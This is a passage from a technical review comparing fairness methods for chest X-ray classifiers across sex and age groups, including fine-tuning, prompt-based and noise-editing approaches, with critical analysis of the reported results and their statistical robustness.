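| Balanced and penalised | 0.877 ± 0.004 | 0.116 ± 0.010 | 0.045 ± 0.010 | 0.799 ± 0.006 | 0.048 ± 0.011 | 0.062 ± 0.027 |
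| Last-layer | 0.869 ± 0.007 | 0.130 ± 0.006 | 0.061 ± 0.006 | 0.801 ± 0.004 | 0.080 ± 0.010 | 0.061 ± 0.009 |
| Bias gradient | 0.874 ± 0.005 | 0.118 ± 0.009 | 0.047 ± 0.009 | 0.802 ± 0.005 | 0.064 ± 0.006 | 0.065 ± 0.020 |
| FairPrune | 0.829 ± 0.049 | 0.123 ± 0.037 | 0.063 ± 0.027 | 0.771 ± 0.044 | 0.068 ± 0.020 | 0.058 ± 0.020 |
| Unit pruning | 0.872 ± 0.010 | 0.111 ± 0.011 | 0.043 ± 0.010 | 0.801 ± 0.005 | 0.071 ± 0.010 | 0.058 ± 0.014 |
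| BMFT | 0.877 ± 0.008 | 0.116 ± 0.008 | 0.043 ± 0.006 | 0.803 ± 0.005 | 0.070 ± 0.013 | 0.060 ± 0.008 |
| SWiFT | 0.879 ± 0.006 | 0.111 ± 0.011 | 0.042 ± 0.011 | 0.804 ± 0.002 | 0.061 ± 0.009 | 0.058 ± 0.019 |

Yan and colleagues report that, for age with ResNet-50 on CheXpert, SWiFT improved on the best competing method by 34.4% in parity and 34.2% in equalised odds, or 0.031 and 0.013 in absolute terms. The best competitor was FairPrune on one measure and BMFT on the other. The results differ in the other three settings.

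| Age | Parity: baseline | Parity: best competitor | Parity: SWiFT | Odds: baseline | Odds: best competitor | Odds: SWiFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CheXpert | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.059 | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.025 |
| ResNet-50, NIH | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.078 | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.120 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.042 |
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.061 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

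Outside the first row, SWiFT either leads by 0.001 on equalised odds or ties, and a plain fairness penalty matches or beats it on parity in the NIH data.

Part of the parity gap between age groups comes from differences in disease prevalence, and no method should remove that part. On CheXpert, BMFT has a parity gap of 0.108. If the equalised-odds figure is the larger of the differences in true- and false-positive rates, or their sum, error rates can explain at most 0.038 of that gap, and prevalence must explain at least 0.070. SWiFT's parity gap of 0.059 is below that level. If SWiFT separates diseased from healthy patients about as well as BMFT at its threshold, reducing its parity gap further would increase the difference in error rates between age groups.

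Last-layer fine-tuning worked well on photographs but widened the parity gap by age in all four X-ray settings. Yan and colleagues write that it generally gave higher AUC and lower bias than full fine-tuning, but the X-ray results for age mostly show the opposite. As with the XGBoost head, the fixed features probably still contained information about age.

### How often each method beat the baseline

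Two attributes, two datasets and two networks give eight settings. The table shows in how many of these each method did strictly better than the baseline.

| | Higher AUC | Smaller parity gap | Smaller equalised-odds gap | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWiFT | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| BMFT | 5 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Bias gradient descent/ascent | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Penalised | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Balanced and penalised | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
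| Balanced | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit pruning | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| FairPrune | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Last-layer | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A method that changed the three measures at random and independently would improve all of them in about one setting out of eight. Only SWiFT and perhaps BMFT did notably better than that. Unit pruning narrowed the equalised-odds gap but lowered AUC in every setting. Balancing the data without a penalty brought almost no improvement.

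Counting wins treats a change of 0.001 the same as a change of 0.05, and many of the wins are tiny. A stricter test requires a change to exceed the sum of the two standard deviations. Only two of SWiFT's 24 comparisons with the baseline pass, both for age on CheXpert with ResNet-50. Three other fairness gains pass: unit pruning on parity by sex (ResNet-50, NIH), and the two penalised versions of fine-tuning on parity by age (DenseNet-121, NIH).

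This test is strict for averages of five runs, so some of the smaller gains may be real. But all five folds use the same test images and share most of their training images, so the standard deviations leave out much of the uncertainty about results on new patients. Yan and colleagues report no significance tests.

### Whether the ranking holds

A hospital choosing a method from published results needs the methods to rank similarly on its own patients. The rank correlation between CheXpert and NIH is 1 if the nine methods rank in the same order on both datasets, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

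| CheXpert against NIH | AUC | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, sex | 0.55 | −0.14 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50, age | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| DenseNet-121, sex | 0.25 | −0.58 | 0.19 |
| DenseNet-121, age | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

With nine methods, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only one of the twelve correlations does. For parity by sex, the methods' ranking tends to reverse between CheXpert and NIH. With DenseNet-121, SWiFT ranks second on CheXpert and last on NIH, while FairPrune goes from eighth to first.

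The ranking of the methods changed less between networks than between hospitals. For the equalised-odds gap, the correlations between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 were 0.69 for sex and 0.76 for age on CheXpert, and 0.84 for sex and 0.61 for age on NIH. Some of this agreement arises because both networks were tested on the same images.

SWiFT was more consistent than the table suggests. It ranked first or joint first on AUC in seven settings and on equalised odds in seven, but its rank on parity varied from first to last.

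Yan and colleagues also conclude that larger biases are easier to correct, citing reductions in the equalised-odds gap of 45.9% for age and 23.1% for sex on CheXpert with ResNet-50. But those percentages match the reductions in the parity gap in their results. The equalised-odds gap fell by nearly equal amounts, 51% for age and 46% for sex. Xue and colleagues had concluded from skin images that smaller biases are easier to correct, and there is little evidence for either generalisation.

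### Choices made on a test set

SWiFT's best result was for age on CheXpert with ResNet-50, the same setting Yan and colleagues used to examine their design choices. They plotted performance against the number of fine-tuning passes and settled on 10, and they compared ways of rescaling the importances and resetting the head. If they chose the winning version after seeing these results, the CheXpert figures overstate how well SWiFT would do on new data. In that case, the results on NIH and with DenseNet-121, where the gains are much smaller, give a fairer estimate.

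The other methods may not have been tuned as carefully. Yan and colleagues do not describe how they tuned the eight competitors on X-rays, and one of the eight is their own earlier method. A method's results can depend heavily on the set-up, as they did for BMFT. On Fitzpatrick-17k, a collection of skin images, Xue and colleagues reported that BMFT cut the equalised-odds gap between light and dark skin from 0.1745 to 0.0055. In the SWiFT experiments, which used different training images and settings, BMFT cut the gap on the same collection from 0.159 to 0.114.

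### Which part of SWiFT does the work

The ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, include these results for age on CheXpert with ResNet-50:

| | AUC | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.871 | 0.109 | 0.051 |
| No reset of the head | 0.873 | 0.104 | 0.044 |
| Full reset | 0.876 | 0.106 | 0.043 |
| Partial reset (SWiFT) | 0.873 | 0.059 | 0.025 |
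| Partial reset, z-score rescaling | 0.880 | 0.087 | 0.040 |

Nearly all of the improvement in parity depends on resetting the right part of the head. Without a reset, SWiFT did about as well as balanced and penalised fine-tuning, which has no mask and reached 0.098 and 0.044. Oddly, a partial reset works much better than no reset or a full one. The full reset gave a higher AUC, which does not fit the explanation that a full reset destroys useful knowledge.

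The choice of optimiser may explain why the mask M contributed so little. For X-rays, Yan and colleagues used Adam, which divides each weight's average gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. If M multiplies all of a weight's gradients by 0.2, the average and the measure of size shrink by the same factor, so the step stays almost the same. Unless the code applies M after this division, M would barely affect how far the feature extractor's weights move, though it would still determine which weights in the head are reset.

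The mask has been tested directly only on skin images, with a simpler optimiser that lacks this division, so those tests do not settle this for X-rays. The mask did help on skin images. On Fitzpatrick-17k, AUC was 0.668 with SWiFT's mask, 0.622 with a yes-or-no mask and 0.615 with random values, and the equalised-odds gaps were 0.096, 0.102 and 0.128 respectively. Leaving out either of the two fine-tuning stages also removed most of the benefit on skin images, but this has not been tested on X-rays either.

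SWiFT needed fewer images than the main experiment used. On CheXpert, using a fifth of the debiasing set (about 2,070 images) considerably narrowed the gaps between age groups and hardly changed AUC.

### Five age groups

Splitting patients at age 65 can hide poor performance in a narrower age group on either side, so Yan and colleagues also ran SWiFT with five age groups. They applied the bias loss to the two groups with the highest and lowest AUC. The results are for ResNet-50 on CheXpert.

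| | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC | AUC gap, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.871 ± 0.005 | 0.813 ± 0.005 | 0.072 ± 0.007 |
| SWiFT | 0.880 ± 0.001 | 0.825 ± 0.002 | 0.068 ± 0.004 |

The gap barely changed, but AUC in the worst-served group rose by 0.012, more than the two standard deviations combined. AUC in the best-served group also rose, from about 0.885 to 0.893. Judged by worst-group performance, this is the most encouraging result in the study, but it comes from the dataset that informed the method's design, and none of the other eight methods was tested in the same way. The test involved several groups of one attribute, although Yan and colleagues call the setting multi-attribute. They did not try to correct for sex and age together.

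## Experiments with learned prompts and edited inputs on frozen models

Prompt methods freeze a pretrained network and train a small set of extra numbers that enter it with the image or text. Several of these methods narrowed the equalised-odds gap between women and men on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The largest comparison of these methods did not test age, and some of its results are hard to trust because it contains repeated figures.

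Prompts are attractive because they are small. The CLIP model in that comparison has 150 million parameters, while most of the prompt methods train between 8,000 and 3.6 million. A hospital could keep one frozen network and store a different set of prompts for each task.

### Visual prompt tuning

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. With 224 by 224 pixels and patches 16 pixels wide, there are 196 patches. The network adds one more vector, the class token, which gathers information from the patches layer by layer and finally goes to the classification head. Visual prompt tuning inserts M further vectors:

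[class token, prompt 1, …, prompt M, patch 1, …, patch 196]

Training updates only the prompts and the head, using the usual cross-entropy loss. The prompts do not correspond to any part of the image, but they affect what information the class token collects, because each vector in a transformer can attend to all the others. *Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Parkhimchyk, 2026) describes a shallow version, which adds prompts only before the first layer, and a deep version, which adds new prompts before every layer.

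Because prompts are small, adapting one network separately to each group of patients also takes few resources. Parkhimchyk found that this can improve performance for minority groups, but the chest X-ray experiments grouped patients by race, not by sex or age. Like the stratified baseline described earlier, separate prompts require knowing a new patient's group.

### Fair-VPT's cleaner and target prompts

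A frozen network can pass its biases on to the new task. Park and Byun showed this in *Fair-VPT* with celebrity photographs, predicting the label "attractive" and comparing men with women. The equalised-odds gap was 0.823 when they classified the frozen network's features without training anything, and 0.321 with trained prompts and a trained head, so training reduced a bias that was already in the frozen features.

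Their remedy divides the prompts into two sets. Target prompts are meant to hold information about the disease, and cleaner prompts are meant to absorb information about the sensitive attribute. For a chest X-ray classifier and sex, training works like this:

1. Run the image through the network with all prompts visible, and train the resulting class token to predict disease.
2. Run the same image through again with the target prompts hidden, and train that class token to predict sex.
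3. Add a contrastive loss that pushes the features from the two runs apart, so that the two sets of prompts learn different things.
4. Freeze all the prompts, hide the cleaner ones, and train a new disease head on what remains.

The finished classifier does not need the patient's sex as an input. However, information about sex can still reach the class token through the image patches, which remain visible to it when the cleaner prompts are hidden. On the celebrity photographs, the method cut the equalised-odds gap from 0.321 to 0.120. The lowest accuracy for any combination of sex and label rose from 52.7% to 66.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.6%.

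### Text prompts and the sex direction

A CLIP-type model can classify an X-ray by comparing its vector with the vectors of short phrases, such as "chest pneumothorax". CoOp, a method for tuning text prompts, replaces the handwritten words around the disease name with learned vectors:

[v₁, v₂, …, v_K, disease name]

The score for class c is then

score_c = exp(cos(image, text_c) / τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(image, text_k) / τ)

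where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and τ is a constant. Training changes only the vectors v, which come to about 8,000 numbers in the comparison below.

Text also offers a way to remove information about sex without any images. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, start with phrases that mention only the unwanted attribute, such as "a photo of a male". If a is the vector for such a phrase and z is the vector for a class, the debiased class vector is

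z′ = z − a (a · z) / (a · a)

This projection removes the part of z that points along a. Suppose a = (1, 0) and the vector for "pneumonia" is (0.3, 0.9). Two X-rays that show the same evidence of disease, one from a man and one from a woman, have the vectors (0.5, 0.6) and (−0.5, 0.6). Their similarity to "pneumonia", found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, is 0.69 for the man and 0.39 for the woman. After the projection, "pneumonia" becomes (0, 0.9) and both similarities are 0.54.

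A few phrases may describe the sex direction poorly, so Chuang and colleagues add a correction based on pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". They choose the projection P that minimises

‖P − P₀‖² + (λ / n) Σ ‖P zᵢ − P zⱼ‖²

where P₀ is the plain projection and the sum runs over n such pairs. The second term makes the two members of each pair similar after projection. On the task of recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, the corrected version raised worst-group accuracy from 75.9% to 82.2% with one CLIP model and from 72.8% to 76.1% with another.

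These results may not carry over to chest X-rays. The method assumes that sex changes an image's vector in the same direction as it changes a phrase's vector. CLIP learned that direction from ordinary pictures and captions on the internet, which are a poor guide to how a man's chest X-ray differs from a woman's.

*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) places trainable vectors in front of the text. It trains them against an adversary that tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the similarities between images and phrases.

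### How DualFairVL combines text and image prompts

*Toward Robust Medical Fairness* argues that correcting only the text or only the images leaves the two out of step. Its method, DualFairVL, corrects both, using a frozen CLIP model with one branch for disease and one for sex:

1. Compute a text vector for the disease and another for sex, and remove part of the sex component from the disease vector.
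2. Use each text vector to pick out relevant patches of the X-ray, and build extra image prompts from them. These prompts differ from one X-ray to the next.
3. Adjust the image prompts at every layer with a small additional network, which produces separate adjustments for the two branches.
4. Train the branches to predict disease and sex respectively, with a further loss that pushes their image features apart.
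5. For a new patient, run only the disease branch.

Step 1 uses a softened projection that divides by a · a + α instead of a · a, with α = 60. It removes half of the sex component if the squared length of a is 60, but less than 2% if it is 1. A smaller α removes more information about sex but also damages the description of the disease.

### Results for sex on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR

*Toward Robust Medical Fairness* compares DualFairVL with 18 other ways of tuning prompts. The experiment used 5% of CheXpert for training, or about 11,000 images, to imitate a hospital with little data. The test sets were 10% of CheXpert and 10% of MIMIC-CXR, and the label was "No Finding". The equalised-odds gap is the larger of the differences in TPR and FPR, and all values are averages of three runs.

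In the table, MaPLe learns prompts for both text and images, and FairCLIP penalizes differences between groups in image-text similarity. The last row is an ordinary CLIP model with all its weights fine-tuned and no fairness method.

| Sex | CheXpert AUC | CheXpert odds | CheXpert parity | MIMIC AUC | MIMIC odds | MIMIC parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual prompt tuning | 0.797 | 0.273 | 0.033 | 0.750 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
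| Visual prompts with an adversary | 0.777 | 0.199 | 0.033 | 0.742 | 0.074 | 0.034 |
| Fair-VPT | 0.791 | 0.210 | 0.031 | 0.757 | 0.073 | 0.034 |
| CoOp | 0.781 | 0.236 | 0.037 | 0.752 | 0.111 | 0.054 |
| CoOp with GroupDRO | 0.797 | 0.193 | 0.014 | 0.745 | 0.068 | 0.038 |
| MaPLe | 0.801 | 0.305 | 0.034 | 0.761 | 0.103 | 0.052 |
| MaPLe with FairCLIP | 0.793 | 0.216 | 0.039 | 0.759 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
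| Text prompts with an adversary | 0.801 | 0.348 | 0.035 | 0.763 | 0.126 | 0.065 |
| Text projection | 0.806 | 0.202 | 0.017 | 0.759 | 0.128 | 0.055 |
| DualFairVL | 0.830 | 0.183 | 0.009 | 0.784 | 0.046 | 0.020 |
| CLIP, all weights fine-tuned | 0.812 | 0.211 | 0.023 | 0.758 | 0.080 | 0.042 |

Fair-VPT cut the equalised-odds gap on CheXpert from 0.273 to 0.210 and lowered AUC from 0.797 to 0.791. On MIMIC-CXR, it improved all three measures. CLIP with all its weights fine-tuned had about the same gap as Fair-VPT on CheXpert and a higher AUC, although nothing in its training addressed fairness. Part of the gap that a fair prompt method corrects may therefore result from keeping the network frozen.

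DualFairVL had the best value in every column. Its lead was clearer for AUC than for the equalised-odds gap on CheXpert. CoOp with GroupDRO came within 0.010 of DualFairVL on that gap and trained only about 8,000 parameters, compared with 3.6 million for DualFairVL.

The large equalised-odds gaps on CheXpert are weak evidence that the classifier missed disease much more often in one sex. The label was "No Finding", so a false positive is a missed disease. This label applies to only about 9% of CheXpert studies. If it is about equally common in women and men, a difference of 0.273 in false-positive rates would produce a parity gap of at least 0.16, but the actual parity gap was 0.033. The 0.273 must therefore be a difference in true-positive rates, so the classifier recognised images without findings much more often in one sex. By the same reasoning, the false-positive rates differed by at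 most about 0.06. The fall from 0.273 to 0.210 is therefore little evidence of whether Fair-VPT made missed disease more equal.

### Improving one gap and worsening the other

Adding FairCLIP to MaPLe reduced the equalised-odds gap on CheXpert from 0.305 to 0.216 but increased the parity gap from 0.034 to 0.039. On HAM10000, a collection of skin images, Fair-VPT reduced the parity gap between the sexes from 0.092 to 0.086 but increased the equalised-odds gap from 0.293 to 0.334.

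A method can also narrow both gaps at one hospital and do badly at another. Text projection had the third-smallest parity gap of the 19 prompt methods on CheXpert but the second-largest on MIMIC-CXR, where it also had the largest equalised-odds gap. Across all 19 methods, the rank correlation between the two datasets is about 0.6 for the equalised-odds gap and about 0.1 for the parity gap. Yan and colleagues likewise found that the ranking by parity for sex did not carry over between CheXpert and NIH.

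### Repeated figures

Some results in this comparison appear twice under different names. Each row below lists two experiments that should have produced different numbers, with the AUC, equalised-odds gap and parity gap reported for both. CoCoOp and CPT are other prompt methods, and FSCL+ is a contrastive method.

| AUC, odds, parity | First appearance | Second appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8011, 0.3482, 0.0347 | Text prompts with an adversary: sex, CheXpert | MaPLe with GroupDRO: race, CheXpert |
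| 0.7465, 0.0906, 0.0512 | CoCoOp: sex, MIMIC-CXR | CPT: sex, MIMIC-CXR |
| 0.7815, 0.1953, 0.0407 | Visual prompts with FSCL+: sex, CheXpert | CoOp: race, CheXpert |
| 0.7772, 0.2052, 0.0289 | CoCoOp with FairCLIP: sex, CheXpert | Visual prompts with an adversary: race, CheXpert |

Three measures are very unlikely to match to the last digit by chance even once, let alone four times. The most likely explanation is copying errors, which would make at least one result in each pair wrong. The results for eye images contain a fifth repeat. None of the repeats involves DualFairVL, Fair-VPT or plain visual prompt tuning, so those rows may be correct, but so many repeats make the whole table less trustworthy.

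The full DualFairVL method had a larger equalised-odds gap than two versions that used only some of its parts. Averaged over the out-of-distribution tests, its gap was 0.080, compared with 0.053 for a version using only image prompts shared by all patients and 0.045 for one using only prompts built for each image. The full method had the best AUC and parity gap, but the equalised-odds results contradict the claim in *Toward Robust Medical Fairness* that its fairness is consistently superior.

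### Debiased noise editing

Some hospitals may have access to a pretrained network only through an online service that takes an image and returns its feature vector. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Noise Editing on Foundation Models for Fair Medical Image Classification*, designed a method for this case. It learns a single noise pattern and adds it to every image before sending it:

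1. Train a classifier g to predict sex from the feature vectors that the service returns.
2. Freeze g and start with an empty pattern ε of the same size as the image.
3. Adjust ε so that g fails on the edited images, using the loss −cross-entropy(sex, g(φ(x + ε))) + λ‖ε‖, where φ is the frozen network and x an image. The second term keeps the pattern faint.
4. Add the finished pattern to every image and train a disease head on the new feature vectors.

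Women and men receive the same pattern, so a hospital does not need to know a new patient's sex. The noise was strongest over the breasts and text printed on the X-rays. Step 3 normally needs the network's gradients, which an online service may not provide. In that case, a "black-box" version tries small random changes to the pattern, in both directions, and keeps the change that lowers the loss most.

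Adding the same pattern to every image exploits how one network and one sex classifier respond, but does not delete information as cropping does. A new classifier trained on the edited images might still recognise sex. The gaps in disease detection are therefore a better test of the method than its success in preventing g from identifying sex.

Jin and colleagues tested it on CheXpert after exaggerating the link between sex and disease in the training data. For pleural effusion and edema, the training set had 5,000 healthy men, 500 diseased men, 500 healthy women and 5,000 diseased women. The pneumonia set was smaller but had the same 10-to-1 skew. In the test sets, half of the patients of each sex had the disease.

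| | Effusion: TPR gap | FPR gap | Accuracy | Pneumonia: TPR gap | FPR gap | Accuracy | Edema: TPR gap | FPR gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.570 | 0.405 | 0.729 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.596 | 0.390 | 0.420 | 0.745 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.505 | 0.415 | 0.743 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.430 | 0.390 | 0.760 |
| GroupDRO | 0.580 | 0.410 | 0.723 | 0.560 | 0.600 | 0.610 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.748 |
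| Noise editing | 0.230 | 0.285 | 0.751 | 0.250 | 0.380 | 0.613 | 0.170 | 0.275 | 0.756 |
| Noise editing, black-box | 0.250 | 0.370 | 0.728 | 0.270 | 0.350 | 0.615 | 0.155 | 0.340 | 0.751 |

For effusion, the equalised-odds gap (the larger of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates) halved from 0.570 to 0.285. If both rates were higher in women, as the skewed training data would suggest, the parity gap also fell, from about 0.49 to 0.26. The ordinary version slightly raised accuracy for all three diseases. Jin and colleagues do not report AUC, so these gains could come partly from scores that suit the decision threshold better.

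The test sets had only 200 patients in each combination of sex and disease status, or 100 for pneumonia, but a fall of 0.3 is far larger than chance would explain. A bigger limitation is the artificial training data, in which 91% of the women and 9% of the men had the disease. In the real CheXpert data, effusion is equally common in both sexes. The experiment shows that the noise can weaken a very strong shortcut, but not that it would help with the much smaller sex gaps found in practice. Even after editing, the gaps were several times the 0.05 difference that Marcinkevičs and colleagues started with on MIMIC-CXR.

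The competing methods were also at a disadvantage. The training set already contained equal numbers of women and men, so balancing it by sex alone would change nothing. Balancing by sex and disease together would have made the comparison fairer.

### Age and the NIH dataset

Most of the evidence on age comes from studies that adapt CLIP-type models without trying to debias them. In *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,200 NIH images, 200 for each of six diseases. For each disease, they aimed for 50 images each of younger men, younger women, older men and older women, with the age groups split at 60. The models classified each image as one of the six diseases.

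Fine-tuning on this balanced set made one model fairer and the others less fair. For GLoRIA, the equalised-odds gap between the sexes fell from 0.029 to 0.014. For one version of MedCLIP, it rose from 0.023 to 0.068, and the gap between the age groups rose from 0.030 to 0.035. Sun and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model, because all the models used the same balanced data.

The test set had about 240 images, or 20 women and 20 men per disease, which is too few to support that conclusion firmly. On a test set this size, a classifier with a true accuracy of 60% for each sex would on average show an equalised-odds gap of about 0.08 by the paper's formula, which is larger than any of the values above.

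The results also show that choosing the model with the smallest gap between groups can mean accepting worse performance for some of them. After full fine-tuning, GLoRIA's F1 scores for the four groups ranged only from 0.471 to 0.509. The transformer version of MedCLIP scored 0.711 for younger men, 0.574 for older men and 0.520 for younger women. Its gaps were much wider, but all three of these scores were higher than GLoRIA's best.

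### The wording of a prompt

Results can also vary with the wording of handwritten prompts. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Fay, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026) used the model MedImageInsight to detect pneumonia in adults and children. On datasets similar to its training data, changing only the wording of the text prompt altered the true-positive rate by up to 56% and the Matthews correlation coefficient by up to 46%. This coefficient measures agreement between decisions and labels, and is 0 for random guessing.

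These differences are much larger than most of the sex and age gaps in this literature. An audit that uses only one phrase per disease may therefore measure the effect of the phrase as much as the model's fairness. A developer comparing two models should test several wordings on each.

Fay and colleagues reduced this dependence by combining several text and image vectors into an ensemble. Compared with training a new head on the frozen features, the ensemble improved the Matthews coefficient by 6% in the sex analysis and 17% in the age analysis. These performance gains do not show whether the gap between groups narrowed, but they suggest that a hospital with few labelled images could try better prompts before training anything.

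### Adversarial training of the whole CLIP model

Freezing the network limits how much information about sex a method can remove. In *AdFair-CLIP*, Yi, Xiong and colleagues (2025) instead trained the image and text encoders on X-rays and reports. They combined CLIP's usual matching of images to text with an adversary that predicted sex from the features of both encoders.

The test set contained 450 CheXpert images, 90 for each of five diseases. The table shows the results for sex. "No extra training" means classification by text prompts alone. The other two settings use a new head trained on 10% of the labelled CheXpert data, and "from MIMIC-CXR" means the encoders were first trained on that dataset.

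| Setting | Method | AUC | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | CLIP | 0.839 | 0.053 | 0.116 |
| No extra training | Text prompts with an adversary | 0.840 | 0.037 | 0.100 |
| No extra training | AdFair-CLIP | 0.846 | 0.028 | 0.087 |
| New head | CLIP | 0.860 | 0.061 | 0.070 |
| New head | AdFair-CLIP | 0.863 | 0.022 | 0.051 |
| New head, from MIMIC-CXR | CLIP | 0.850 | 0.069 | 0.106 |
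| New head, from MIMIC-CXR | AdFair-CLIP | 0.855 | 0.033 | 0.090 |

AdFair-CLIP improved all three measures in every setting, which few methods in earlier sections did. But equalised odds improved by only 0.02 to 0.03. Standard deviations across three random seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.052 over all the measures, and each sex had only about 45 test images per disease. The consistent improvement is encouraging, but its size is uncertain.

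The second row is the method from *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, which narrowed both gaps here. In the DualFairVL comparison, it had the largest equalised-odds gap on CheXpert of the 19 methods. The two studies used different diseases and base models. The DualFairVL figure is also one of the repeated ones, so the conflict may be partly due to an error.

### Debiasing one attribute at the expense of another

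Most of these studies correct one attribute at a time and do not check the others. In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) did check the other attributes, using models that write full radiology reports instead of giving disease scores. They froze the language model and image encoder and trained small added modules, with a penalty on how much the model's internal features revealed about age, sex or race.

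They judged the reports by an equity-scaled score:

score = M / (1 + Δ)

where M is overall quality in points out of 100 and Δ is the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups. On MIMIC-CXR, correcting for one attribute typically raised the score for that attribute and lowered it for the other two. Correcting for age, for example, lowered the scores for sex.

This score combines quality and fairness but exaggerates small gaps. With M = 30 and Δ = 1, the score is 15. Cutting Δ to 0.5 raises the score to 20, and so does raising M to 40 while Δ stays at 1. Bhosale and colleagues therefore also measured the gaps directly, comparing age groups only among patients of the same sex and race, and comparing the sexes only among patients of the same age group and race. RadGraph-F1 measures how many clinical facts match the radiologist's report, and GREEN counts clinically significant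 errors.

| | Age gap, RadGraph-F1 | Age gap, GREEN | Sex gap, RadGraph-F1 | Sex gap, GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad, an existing model | 0.104 | 0.173 | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| Corrected for age | 0.082 | 0.149 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| Corrected for sex | 0.093 | 0.160 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| Corrected for age, sex and race | 0.073 | 0.129 | 0.011 | 0.027 |

The conflict here is milder than it appears from the equity-scaled scores. Correcting for age widened the sex gap on RadGraph-F1 from 0.012 to 0.016 but narrowed it on GREEN. Correcting for sex narrowed the age gap on both measures. Bhosale and colleagues point out that age, sex and race are correlated in MIMIC-CXR, so removing information about one can help or harm another.

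Correcting for all three attributes together narrowed every gap in the table and reduced the age gaps more than correcting for age alone did. So developers who can record several attributes for the training patients have some reason to correct for them together, though this evidence comes from written reports and may not hold for disease classifiers.
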